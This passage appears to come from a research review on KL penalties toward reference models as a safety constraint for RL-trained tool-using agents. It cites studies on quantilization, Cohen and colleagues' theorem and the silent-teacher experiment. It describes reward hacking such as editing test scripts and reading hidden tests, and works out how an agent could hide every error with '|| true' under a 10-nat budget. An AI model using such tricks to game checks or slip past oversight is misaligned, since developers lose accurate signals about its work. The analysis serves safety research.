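The gains in function calling remain after fine-tuning, but the gain on operating-system tasks, the closest to the disk example, disappears. The original base model probably lacked familiarity with the expected format more than knowledge of shell commands, since a modest amount of fine-tuning was enough for it to catch up.

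An ablation by Jiang and colleagues is some evidence against the view that trajectories are what matters. When they left out the pages retrieved from the web and kept the curated agent data, the fine-tuned model scored 49.86 on BFCL-v2, well below the 62.12 of the model with no extra pretraining. They explain that a model can overfit to patterns in the curated data when no other data dilutes them. A reference with the same problem would give high probability to those patterns in situations where they don't belong.

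The Alice AI team compared two versions of its own model more directly. After the same initial fine-tuning, a checkpoint that had gone through the reasoning stage without any tool-use data did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories during pretraining narrowed the gap substantially, and on some tasks the new model matched or beat Qwen. In reinforcement learning, the version with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level. The team gives no figures for either comparison. It does publish scores from before and after the whole reasoning stage, such as a rise from 31.0% to 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real repositories. But that stage also included a lot of mathematics and programming, so the rise can't be attributed to trajectories.

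The team does report separate gains for some kinds of data. About a billion tokens of search trajectories added roughly 3 points on BrowseCompPlus, a search benchmark, and software-engineering data added 7 points on an internal test. Adding new domains helped more than adding tasks in existing ones, which suggests that the model learns particular tools and situations more than a general skill of acting. If so, an agent-tuned reference may be no better than a web-text prior for tools unlike those it was trained on.

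*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied mid-training for general tool use with a mixture of 20.3 billion tokens. Filtered web pages, PDFs and code make up 10.8 billion. Another 7.7 billion are exercises and trajectories that a Qwen model wrote from those documents. Only 1.8 billion come from trajectories built around actual APIs and skills, rollouts in synthetic environments, and an existing collection of agent traces. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the mixture, then compared them with models that skipped mid-training. Both groups received the same fine-tuning, and the comparison was made with and without reinforcement learning. The mixture improved results on all three benchmarks in both settings, with the largest gains on multi-turn and interactive tasks. However, general text alone raised scores in the experiment by Sun and colleagues,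 so some of MidTool's gain may come from additional training of any kind.

Training on data from entirely simulated tools also seems to help. Castellani and colleagues report gains for Qwen3 models of several sizes, including on benchmarks with real APIs, and conclude that tool-use skills learned in simulation may transfer to some real environments. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on τ²-bench after training only on simulated trajectories, with no dedicated reinforcement learning.

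Training on agent trajectories makes competent runs more likely, which improves coverage. A direct test would take a web-text prior and an agent-tuned checkpoint from the same model, train an agent to the same success rate with each as the reference, and compare the agents' KL divergences from their references.

### Whose behaviour the reference describes

A high probability under an agent-tuned reference means that a teacher model would often have taken this action in this context, in runs that passed the developers' filter. This is evidence about what works in training environments, but only weak evidence of how often a careful administrator would do the same.

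The frequencies of operations in agent training data are partly a design choice. When building reinforcement learning tasks, the LongCat team lowers the chance of sampling tools it has already used, and MidTool's planner favours multi-turn runs over trivial ones. Both choices improve the training data, but a model trained on it can learn to treat an operation as common because the designers wanted more examples of it. This matters less once the request is in the context, since a request to delete a file makes a deletion likely under any reference. With a vague request, such as one to free some space, the design choices can affect the model's probabilities more.

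IQuest Research's model made 35 tool-call errors in a single long task because the tool names and parameters didn't match those it knew. An agent built on IQuest-Q1 traced the failures across 6,054 calls and found that the training data leaned heavily towards one tool-call format. If a reference were trained on similar data, an ordinary action could look like a large departure from it just because its format was unfamiliar.

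Outsiders can rarely check for such effects. The developers discussed in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* don't release their synthetic datasets or describe in detail how they made them. With a web-text prior, outsiders can at least search the public web for a command.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained versions were worse at predicting text of every kind tested, including chat data, and remained worse after further training on those texts. When continuing their own output, they also gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The study tested 2024 chat models writing prose, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. If the pattern holds, a reference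 frozen after reinforcement learning would penalize a sensible but unusual command much more than a reference frozen after mid-training.

### Optimization inherited from the teacher

The teacher models that generate agent trajectories have usually been optimized for success. MidTool's trajectories come partly from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the Alice AI team reuses runs from its own reinforcement learning. If the reference is trained on such trajectories, a constraint meant to limit optimization keeps the agent close to an optimizer.

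This matters for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. IQuest Research based its blocking rules on hacking it had observed. It also audits for agents that retrieve leaked fixes, read hidden tests or modify evaluation scripts, and excludes confirmed cases from training. Some cases will presumably get past any audit, and training on them raises the probability that the reference assigns to hacking.

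A small increase in the reference's probability of cheating greatly reduces the KL penalty for it. Suppose an agent would gain from editing the test script in 10% of runs. If the reference edits the script with probability 0.0001, the agent's penalty for doing so is about 0.60 nats. If the reference has learned this behaviour and edits the script with probability 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02 nats, a thirtieth as much. A web-text prior has been trained on text about cheating on tests, but not on runs in which an agent cheated and passed.

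### Runs that rightly stopped

Suppose the only large folder on the full disk contains unlabelled backups. In 60 of 100 runs the teacher stops and asks the operator what they are, and in the other 40 it deletes them. The environment's check measures free space, so only the 40 deletions pass. A model that learns to imitate the passing runs perfectly will delete the backups every time, although the teacher did so in only 40% of its runs.

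Filtering for success is a form of quantilization. Let μ(τ) be the teacher's probability of a run τ, and s its success rate on the task. After filtering, each successful run has probability μ(τ)/s and every other run has probability zero. A quantilizer over whole runs gives the same distribution if it scores success as 1 and failure as 0, with q = s. In the backup example s is 0.40, so filtering multiplies the probability of deletion by 2.5, from 0.40 to 1. Filtering also keeps careless runs that happened to succeed, because it checks only the outcome.

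*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) observes that training on filtered outcomes commonly treats successful trajectories as "imitable units", whereas methods that account for failure add signals for individual steps. The filters often rule out inaction. IQuest Research requires that a solution which does nothing must fail its post-training coding tasks. This is sensible, because a test that passes without any work measures nothing, but it also means that no task in the set can have doing nothing as its correct answer. The LongCat team validates its rubrics for reinforcement learning until they consistently reject incomplete trajectories.

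The loss isn't inevitable. MidTool includes cases where the agent has to ask for missing information, and some of the conversations that Xu and colleagues generated include a refusal. Developers can write tasks in which success means stopping, but only for the situations they think of. A human record would contain cases where stopping is right without anyone planning them.

### A bound relative to the model's own harm

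The two selections multiply. If a developer filters a teacher's runs for success and a quantilizer then selects the best fraction q of the resulting reference, the expected cost satisfies

Σ π(τ) c(τ) ≤ (1/(q·s)) · Σ μ(τ) c(τ)

With a success rate of 0.25 and q = 0.1, the limit is 40 times the teacher's expected cost. The usual statement of the theorem gives the limit as 10 times the reference's expected cost. Both are correct, because the reference's expected cost may be up to four times the teacher's. Audits that remove harmful runs can bring the actual figure well below the limit.

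An agent-tuned reference has one advantage, which is that agent developers already own environments where they can estimate Carey's k, the limit on the reference's average hidden loss. If n independent runs contain no harmful event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million clean runs would put the reference's rate below about 3 in a million, and a 0.01-quantilizer's rate below about 3 in 10,000.

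But an automatic check can count only the harms that somebody wrote down, while the theorem also covers harms that nobody did. A container also lacks most of what makes a mistake harmful. Deleting a database there affects no customers, and the container may not include the folder that an administrator would know to leave alone.

### References from recorded human activity

A distribution learned from people avoids several of these problems. In 2022, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI built one for the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining* (VPT). They recorded about 2,000 hours of contractors playing, including every key press and mouse movement, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used that model to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second model to predict the next action from past frames alone,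 which made it a prior over human play.

The researchers next used reinforcement learning to teach this model to craft a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps. To stop the agent from forgetting skills it would need later, they added a KL penalty towards the frozen pretrained policy, as the safety proposals do. Without the penalty, the agent learned only to gather wood and make simple items. With it, the agent eventually crafted diamond pickaxes in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, while training from random weights achieved almost nothing. VPT shows that recorded human behaviour can give enough coverage for a long task, but not that staying close to human behaviour makes an agent safe, since dying in Minecraft has little consequence for a player.

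Later researchers have applied the approach to ordinary computers. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced software that records people doing tasks on their own machines, and a collection of over 22,000 such tasks on three operating systems. A language model wrote the reasoning for each step, so even this data is only partly human. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) followed VPT more closely and extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos. Continued pretraining on these actions raised the success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%.

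Tutorial videos also have a selection problem. Their makers usually prepare the machine beforehand, know which steps will work and cut the failures, so the recordings miss much of the hesitating and checking that a careful person does on an unfamiliar server. Sessions that a company logged during real work would be better, because they would show administrators abandoning a deletion or asking a colleague, and the company's incident records would give some basis for k. But one company's logs would cover far fewer situations than a million containers, and in a new situation the agent would again depend on what its model had learned elsewhere.

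## The case against relying on either kind of reference

An agent will eventually reach a situation that its reference's training data doesn't cover. Some safety researchers argue that a reference trained on either web text or agent trajectories then restrains the agent too little. Some developers who train agents have stopped penalizing them for departing from a fixed reference because they find that the penalty hinders learning.

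### Close to the model but not to the people

The safety argument, from Cohen and colleagues, begins with the difference between a model and the people it imitates. In the earlier example, an agent that exactly copied a model of the administrators was still infinitely far from the administrators themselves. A closer fit doesn't solve this, because the copying agent's divergence from the people is infinite if the model gives any positive probability to an action they never take. Write τ for the trusted people, β for the base model and π for the agent. Training a model to predict people's actions reduces KL(τ ‖ β), and a penalty on the agent reduces KL(π ‖ β), but neither limits KL(π ‖ τ), the agent's divergence from the people.

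The infinite value depends on the people never taking the action. If they took it once in a million times, and the model and the agent once in a hundred, KL(π ‖ τ) would be only about 0.08 nats, although the agent would be 10,000 times as likely as the people to take it. This objection is fairly weak on its own, since a good enough model would make the forbidden action very rare. The paper's main result is about new situations, where even an ideal model can't make the action rare enough.

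### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple actions

An imitator using Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis about the administrators that a computer program could express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As the imitator observes the administrators' actions, it increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. No computer can run this method exactly.

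Let ν be a hypothesis that has predicted the administrators well so far. A slightly longer program, ν′, behaves like ν until some event E first happens, then does whatever earns the agent a near-maximal reward. E could be the first appearance of a new storage tool in the terminal. Before E, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. If ν′ is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. When E happens, the imitator must therefore assign at least about that share of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour, even if no administrator would ever behave that way.

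The extra length Δ has four parts:

- K(U), the length of the shortest program for the agent's utility function. For an agent that adds up its rewards, this is very short.
- K(E), the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event.
- K(vξ), the length of the shortest program for a target value v multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. The program needs this number to tell when it has found a good enough policy. The choice of v is free, so one can pick a value that makes the product simple, perhaps at some cost in reward.
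- d, a small constant for the code that searches through policies and updates the weights.

By Theorem 1, for any v below the best achievable value, some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator stays under a limit proportional to Δ. The proof supports a limit of about 0.69 nats per bit of Δ, though the published bound is looser, at about 1.44 nats per bit. If Δ were 30 bits, a total divergence of about 21 nats would be enough for the agent to pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life.

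The bound includes neither the length of that life nor the amount of demonstration data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing a description of the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with one of the simplest new thing in your second month of life. The argument therefore counts against both kinds of reference, since in the idealized setting a million more agent trajectories would barely raise the budget that an engineer could safely allow.

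Quantilizers face the same problem but are less vulnerable to it. Suppose the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole runs can raise that to at most about one in ten million. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, could behave that way about a quarter of the time. The results differ because a quantilizer caps each action's probability ratio and a KL budget does not.

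Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only the actions with the highest expected utility gain probability, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. In the disk example, an agent allowed to move 0.05 of the probability would move all 0.05 to deleting the database. It could do so even if the reference gave the deletion zero probability, whereas any finite limit on KL would then rule out the deletion.

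### What the theorem assumes

The theorem matters for safety only if policies with near-maximal reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on imperfect reward functions. They have in mind an agent that could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of it away from people. The disk example fits the assumption if utility is the share of the disk freed, because the agent then gains most by deleting everything. If utility instead stops rising once there is enough space for the build, the agent can reach the maximum by deleting the build folder, and a policy with near-maximal reward may be harmless. Limiting the task could therefore avoid the problem, but the designers would have to get the limit right.

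The other large assumption is that the learner weighs every possible program, which a language model doesn't do. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic as a machine-learning algorithm, but regard it as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If the problem exists there, they argue, it may also appear in models as their reasoning gets more careful. This is a reason to look for the effect in real models, which they then did.

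### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The base model was also the reference, so the agent was supposed to stay close to what that model would have written for the teacher.

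Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty for each token but couldn't find a workable setting. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed limit on total KL divergence over a conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

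With 20 nats, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student soon answered with empty lines too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. Both changes took many nats at first and almost none afterwards, because the base model predicted more silence once the conversation was silent. Ten nats were too few for the agent to switch to single spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used nearly all of them to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

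A budget of 10 nats leaves room for very unusual behaviour. If an agent acts exactly like the reference except that some event A always happens, its divergence is −log ρ(A), so 10 nats allows any event that the reference produces at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from the model of them, which is the gap the theory predicts. However, this inference rests on their judgement about the training data, which they didn't check by measurement.

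They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first:

| Question to the judge | Base model over 20-nat agent | Base model over 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 88.7% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 96.0% | 71.0% | 85.7% |

The agents with larger divergence budgets were worse teachers and behaved more simply. Making the conversations longer without changing the total budget didn't weaken the effect. The 10-nat agent left about the same share of its replies empty and the 20-nat agent a larger share, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of the per-token average.

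The experiment supports most of the argument. It shows that a real predictive model lets a policy maintain a simple, unlikely pattern with little penalty, and that reinforcement learning can find and exploit such a pattern. It doesn't show that reward-seeking policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The harm was also mild, since a silent teacher may seem condescending but causes no data loss.

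### Unfamiliar tools as new situations

The experiment concerns dialogue, but applying it to tool calls is a reasonable inference. An agent at a shell prompt could also use many nats on the first instance of a simple pattern and few on each repeat. In most shells, adding `|| true` to the end of a command makes it report success even when it fails. Suppose a harness rewards runs without errors, and the reference gives this ending a probability of 0.01 the first time and 0.90 after that, because earlier commands in the context already end this way. The first use takes 4.6 nats and each later use about 0.1. Over 50 commands the total is about 9.8 nats, so the agent could hide every error and still stay within a 10-nat budget.

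Unfamiliar tools are probably where a web-text prior is weakest. A company might manage its backups with an in-house program whose help page lists a `purge` command. The program isn't in the model's training data, so the model's prediction rests on the name and the help page. It might give `purge` a probability of 0.05 when the request is to free some space, though the company's administrators would never run it without asking. Even a well-made model shouldn't rule the command out on so little information, but an agent that always chose `purge` would then incur a penalty of only 3 nats.

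Training on trajectories would help if they included that program or similar ones. It would also teach the model what usually follows a help page, so fewer situations would be new to it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns the simplest new event in an agent's lifetime, while an administrator mostly cares about what happens on one server this week. An agent-tuned reference could do much better in most weeks and still offer little protection when something new appears.

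### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which gives an action no more probability than any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators does. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.

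Suppose three hypotheses about the administrators have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second hypothesis stays, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The third goes, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two that remain give these probabilities:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| `df -h` | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `du -sh *` | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
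| `rm -rf build` | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql` | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.11 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.89. With the remaining probability of 0.11, the imitator asks a person what to do. The more the hypotheses disagree, as they would about an unfamiliar tool, the more often it asks.

If the true description of the demonstrators is among the hypotheses and α is small enough, it stays in the kept set at every step with high probability. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrators. Questions also become rarer over time. If pₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the sum of pₜ³ over all steps is finite.

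Nobody can build this imitator yet. Its definition requires a search through every computable hypothesis, and Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable approximation. An obvious candidate is an ensemble of separately trained models, where the agent would use the lowest probability that any model gives. They call this a possible step but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Several language models trained on the same crawl could easily make the same mistake about the same tool. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the method would limit how far an agent could exceed its demonstrators, and that the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

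Even a perfect version of this remedy would need trustworthy demonstrators, because its guarantee covers only actions the demonstrators never attempt. Some people who write web text delete the wrong folder, and some do so on purpose. The teacher models that generate agent trajectories sometimes cheat on tests. A pessimistic imitator of either group could still give harmful actions some probability, because some of its demonstrators took them. The remedy therefore suits recorded work by careful administrators much better than the large datasets developers have now.

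### When the reference is too confident

A reference can also fail by ruling out too much. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots, including a hand that has to open a door. They fitted a reference to recordings of an expert, then trained an agent with a KL penalty towards it. The reference was a neural network that gave, for each state, a normal distribution over movements with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

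Far from the recordings, σ₀ should be large, because the network has no evidence of what the expert would do there. It shrank almost to zero instead. Training had used the network's capacity to fit the recorded states, and nothing in the data rewarded it for being uncertain elsewhere. The effect on the penalty follows from the divergence between two normal distributions:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

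Suppose the agent's mean differs from the reference's by 0.5 and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. If the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats, but if σ₀ is 0.01, it is about 1,300. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly towards the reference's mean in exactly the states where that mean is little better than a guess. Rudner and colleagues show that this makes training slow and unstable and leads to worse policies. Setting a minimum σ₀ would keep the penalty from growing without limit, but they argue that the penalty would still pull the agent towards bad movements. A distribution with heavier tails had the same problem, though less severely. They got much better results from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

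Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens and have no σ₀ to shrink, so the mathematics doesn't carry over directly. They can still put nearly all their probability on one option, and the chat models in *Predicting vs. Acting* did this much more than base models. Suppose a server reports its disk usage through an unusual command, and finding out the usage has a utility of 1. An overconfident reference gives the familiar `df -h` a probability of 0.999 and the correct command 0.0001. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy chooses the correct command only about 1.5% of the time. Here the agent just wastes a step, but if the familiar command were `rm -rf build` and the folder held the only copy of a signed release, the agent could delete that copy.

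Cohen and colleagues worry about an imitator that is justifiably uncertain, while Rudner and colleagues found one that was overconfident. Which problem is more likely for tool calls depends on the checkpoint. A base model facing an unfamiliar tool seems more likely to spread its probability widely, and a model frozen after a lot of reinforcement learning seems more likely to be overconfident. An engineer can check for overconfidence by giving the model tools it can't have seen and measuring how widely it spreads its probability, but this wouldn't show whether any of that probability falls on dangerous actions.

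### Developers who drop the penalty

Developers who train agents mostly judge the KL penalty by its effect on scores. The clearest ablation comes from mathematics, not tool use. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, using its starting checkpoint as the reference. After a first stage with a KL coefficient of 0.001, they continued from the same point with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero, and its scores on AIME24, a mathematics competition, barely improved further. They therefore trained all their released models without a penalty. Trained this way, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its average over two mathematics tests and one programming test from 57.8% to 72.8%.

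The result shows that the penalty kept the model close to its reference, as designed, but the reference was worse at mathematics than the developers wanted. Departing from the reference is also fairly safe in mathematics, because a checker can verify the answer and a wrong answer does no damage.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar but weaker result for tool use in *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small models to solve mathematics problems by running Python. One reasons and writes the code, and the other explains in a sentence or two what the code does and what its output means. They removed the KL term, citing earlier suggestions that a model adapts more freely to a new response format and reward without it. They report comparable performance and simpler training. If that is right, the penalty did little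 harm in their case, and they dropped it mainly for convenience.

The same kind of constraint is too weak for Cohen and colleagues and too strong for He and colleagues, perhaps partly because KL divergence grows with the number of choices that change, regardless of how bad the changes are. He and colleagues' starting models average more than 10,000 tokens per AIME24 problem. Over an answer that long, an improvement that shifts each token's distribution by 0.01 nats adds up to 100 nats, five times the budget that was enough for the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment to go silent. If that pattern holds for agents, a penalty strict enough to stop a simple bad habit will often block a broad improvement in skill.

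These results measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the penalty prevents harm. A better experiment would train the same coding agent with and without a penalty, stop both at the same success rate on honest solutions, and count how often each edits the test scripts. Penalizing one run against a web-text prior and another against an agent-tuned checkpoint would also show whether the choice of reference matters.

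### An anchor that moves with the agent

Some developers keep a KL penalty but change its reference. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer. The model can click and type as a person would, or call text-based tools for the same applications. Before training, it called a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks, although tools could have helped in 230. Fan and colleagues gave it a small bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error, except calls to tools that only read information.

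The bonus had no effect when the penalty was for diverging from the base model, because each training step moved the model less than the penalty pulled it back. The penalty was therefore changed to measure divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch of attempts, with a coefficient of 0.02. The share of spreadsheet tasks in which the model used a tool then rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps.

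A penalty of this kind limits how fast the agent changes but not how far. As a rough calculation, if the use of a tool is treated as one yes-or-no choice whose log-odds rise evenly over the 23 steps, each step diverges from the previous policy by less than 0.002 nats, and these divergences add up to about 0.02 nats. The final policy diverges from the original by about 0.54 nats, nearly 30 times that total. With enough steps, an agent could move any distance from its starting point while incurring little penalty. The moving anchor can make training more stable, but it isn't the kind of reference the safety proposals need.

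The agent's accuracy on the 48 held-out tasks didn't improve, and none of them went from failure to success and stayed there. Nearly all of its tool calls ran without an error, but many had no useful effect. None of its 23 find-and-replace calls with search patterns or its 16 file conversions did what the task required. The tools reported success anyway, and the bonus depended on those reports.

The penalty towards the base model had therefore prevented the agent from learning to collect a reward for useless calls. Fan and colleagues present the cancelled bonus as an obstacle, and for their purposes it was. For someone who wants a reference to restrain an agent with a flawed reward, it is weak evidence for the penalty. The penalty would presumably have cancelled a bonus for useful calls too, since it depends only on the change in probabilities. Fan and colleagues also trained each configuration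 only once.

### Where developers keep a fixed reference

Some agent training still uses a fixed reference. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) include a KL term towards a reference model in their method for training agents that search the web and run Python. But they use other parts of the method to address what they call tool abuse, in which a trained model calls a tool even for a question as simple as 1 + 1. The agent must make at least two of every 16 attempts at a question without tools, and it gets less reward for extra calls on questions it usually answers correctly.

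Across nine benchmarks, their three models averaged 18% to 25% fewer tool calls and higher scores than models trained with a standard method. Without the change to the reward, the average number of calls on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, rose from 1.99 to 3.49. The KL term alone evidently didn't keep tool use low. It may have been too weak, or the reference may have given needless calls a fairly high probability because the models had first been fine-tuned on examples of tool use.

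Other developers keep the penalty to protect skills the model already has, and the clearest example is the Minecraft agent described earlier. Liu and Hua (2026), in *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker*, do the same for a model that judges whether a document answers a search query and can look things up when unsure. They write that training it only to answer yes or no destroys its ability to reason at length or call tools. So they add a KL penalty towards the original model on every token except the final answer, where the penalty would stop the model from answering confidently.

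Liu and Hua's penalty, KL(ρ ‖ π), runs in the opposite direction from the one in the safety proposals. It is large when the trained model stops doing things that the reference does, but is much less sensitive to new behaviour. Suppose a model starts deleting the database 5% of the time, the reference would do so one time in a million, and all other actions keep their relative probabilities. KL(ρ ‖ π) is about 0.05 nats, and would be about the same if the reference's rate were one in a billion. KL(π ‖ ρ) is about 0.49 nats in the first case and 0.84 in the second. A developer can therefore truthfully report using a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, even if that penalty preserves the model's skills but does very little to discourage actions the reference would almost never take.

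## How often action sequences appear in pretraining text

Supporters of web text call it rich in procedure, while agent developers call it short of trajectories. Both may be right, because they count different things. Five kinds of material can teach a model which action comes next:

| Material | In the full-disk example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool documentation | The manual page for `du` | The options a command accepts, and sometimes a warning |
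| Code that calls APIs | A nightly cleanup script | Commands in an order fixed beforehand |
| Written procedures | A tutorial on freeing disk space | A goal and the steps towards it |
| Terminal transcripts and logs | A session that somebody pasted into a forum post | Commands with their actual output |
| Full trajectories | The log of an agent that cleared the disk | A request, then each action after the result of the previous one |

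A reference has to supply ρ(a | h), the probability of an action a given a history h that includes observations. Documentation, code and procedures contain many actions but few observations. For example, a script can include a rule for reacting to a failed command, but not the failure itself. Terminal transcripts contain both actions and observations, but people often paste only the last few lines, usually because something has gone wrong. A corpus could therefore contain a lot of text about shell commands but very little that resembles the input a harness gives to a model.

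### A count of written procedures

Before building their GEM pipeline, Xu and colleagues drew about 250,000 text segments at random from Ultra-FineWeb, a web corpus already filtered for quality. A classifier found multi-step operations in about 14% of them. Its prompt covers operations that involve an app, a website, a computer or another machine, with robots and elevators as examples, so work with shells or APIs can only be part of the 14%.

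With a sample this large, chance shifts the result by only about 0.1 percentage points either way. Classifier errors could matter much more. If the classifier recognized 90% of the procedural segments and wrongly accepted 5% of the others, the true share would be about 11%. Xu and colleagues give no error rate. They also count segments instead of tokens, so three lines of instructions in a long passage count as much as a complete manual.

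Xu and colleagues write that these texts "do not contain explicit agentic trajectories". They base this on reading examples, since their classifier had no category for trajectories. They found that the texts contain users' goals, descriptions of tools, and workflows. Their definition of a trajectory also includes the result of each tool call, which they had to generate with a language model.

### Why the retrieval figures are not a rate for the web

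The figures in *Hephaestus* look much higher. The researchers used a text-similarity model to search a large web crawl for the pages closest to a collection of API documentation and action data. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled 71,473 of the retrieved samples and marked 37,714 of them, about 53%, as relevant to agents. (The paper gives the remainder as 33,767, so the two parts add up to eight more than the total.) The researchers then trained a small text classifier on these labels and kept the retrieved pages it scored highest, which cut about 200 billion tokens to 80 billion.

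The 53% describes pages that the researchers had already selected for similarity to agent data. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, of which 20,000 are relevant. A search that returns the 20,000 closest pages might find 10,600 relevant ones, which is 53%. If it returned 200,000 pages, the share could not exceed 10%. The percentage depends on how many pages the researchers retrieve, so it doesn't measure how common the material is.

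The label was also broad, covering documentation for any tool and any text that describes a sequence of steps towards a goal. The paper's high-quality examples include a page on building a toy kitchen out of cardboard and another on adding an event to an e-reader's calendar. The small classifier also made mistakes. In a test on 20,000 samples, Claude agreed that 83% of the pages the classifier accepted were agent data. In one error shown in the paper, the classifier accepted a radio station's page about how to listen online.

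The 80 billion tokens therefore combine documentation with written procedures, and the total doesn't show how much of the text includes observed results. To get sequences of actions and observations, the researchers ran existing agent programs on question-answering and household tasks. Their source list is as ambiguous as their label, since it classes 6.1 billion tokens of source code that calls APIs as trajectory data, while AgentInstruct, a collection of runs that include agents' reasoning and actions, amounts to about 2 million tokens.

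### How a direct count could work

Neither study counts terminal sessions, function calls or agent logs. Researchers could look for them in open corpora such as Dolma, a general pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, or The Stack v2, a large collection of public source code. Searching an n-gram index such as infini-gram would show how often an exact string occurs in trillions of tokens. Useful strings would include the `tool_calls` field that many APIs use and a `$` prompt followed by a common command.

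String counts alone would be a misleading measure of how often action sequences appear. The command `rm -rf build` occurs in scripts, tutorials, warnings and logs, and an API manual can contain the field `tool_calls` without recording a call. Somebody has to read a sample of the matches to see which ones record actions.

Reading a random sample of the whole corpus would not be enough either, because trajectories may be very rare. If they make up one document in 100,000, a sample the size of Xu and colleagues' would contain 2.5 of them on average, and would miss them entirely about 8% of the time. A workable count would combine searching with reading:

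1. Search the corpus for strings that commands, tool calls and logs usually contain, and set the matching documents aside as candidates.
2. Draw one random sample from the candidates and another from everything else.
3. Have people assign each sampled document to one of the five kinds. A document counts as a trajectory only if it shows actions chosen after earlier results.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of its group, then report totals in documents and tokens, along with the dates of the crawl.

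Most of the uncertainty may come from documents that the search misses. Suppose a search of a billion documents yields 2 million candidates, and 5% of them, or 100,000, are trajectories. If readers find no trajectories in a sample of 10,000 of the other documents, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, so up to 300,000 trajectories could remain among those documents. Broad search strings and a large second sample are therefore worth the effort.

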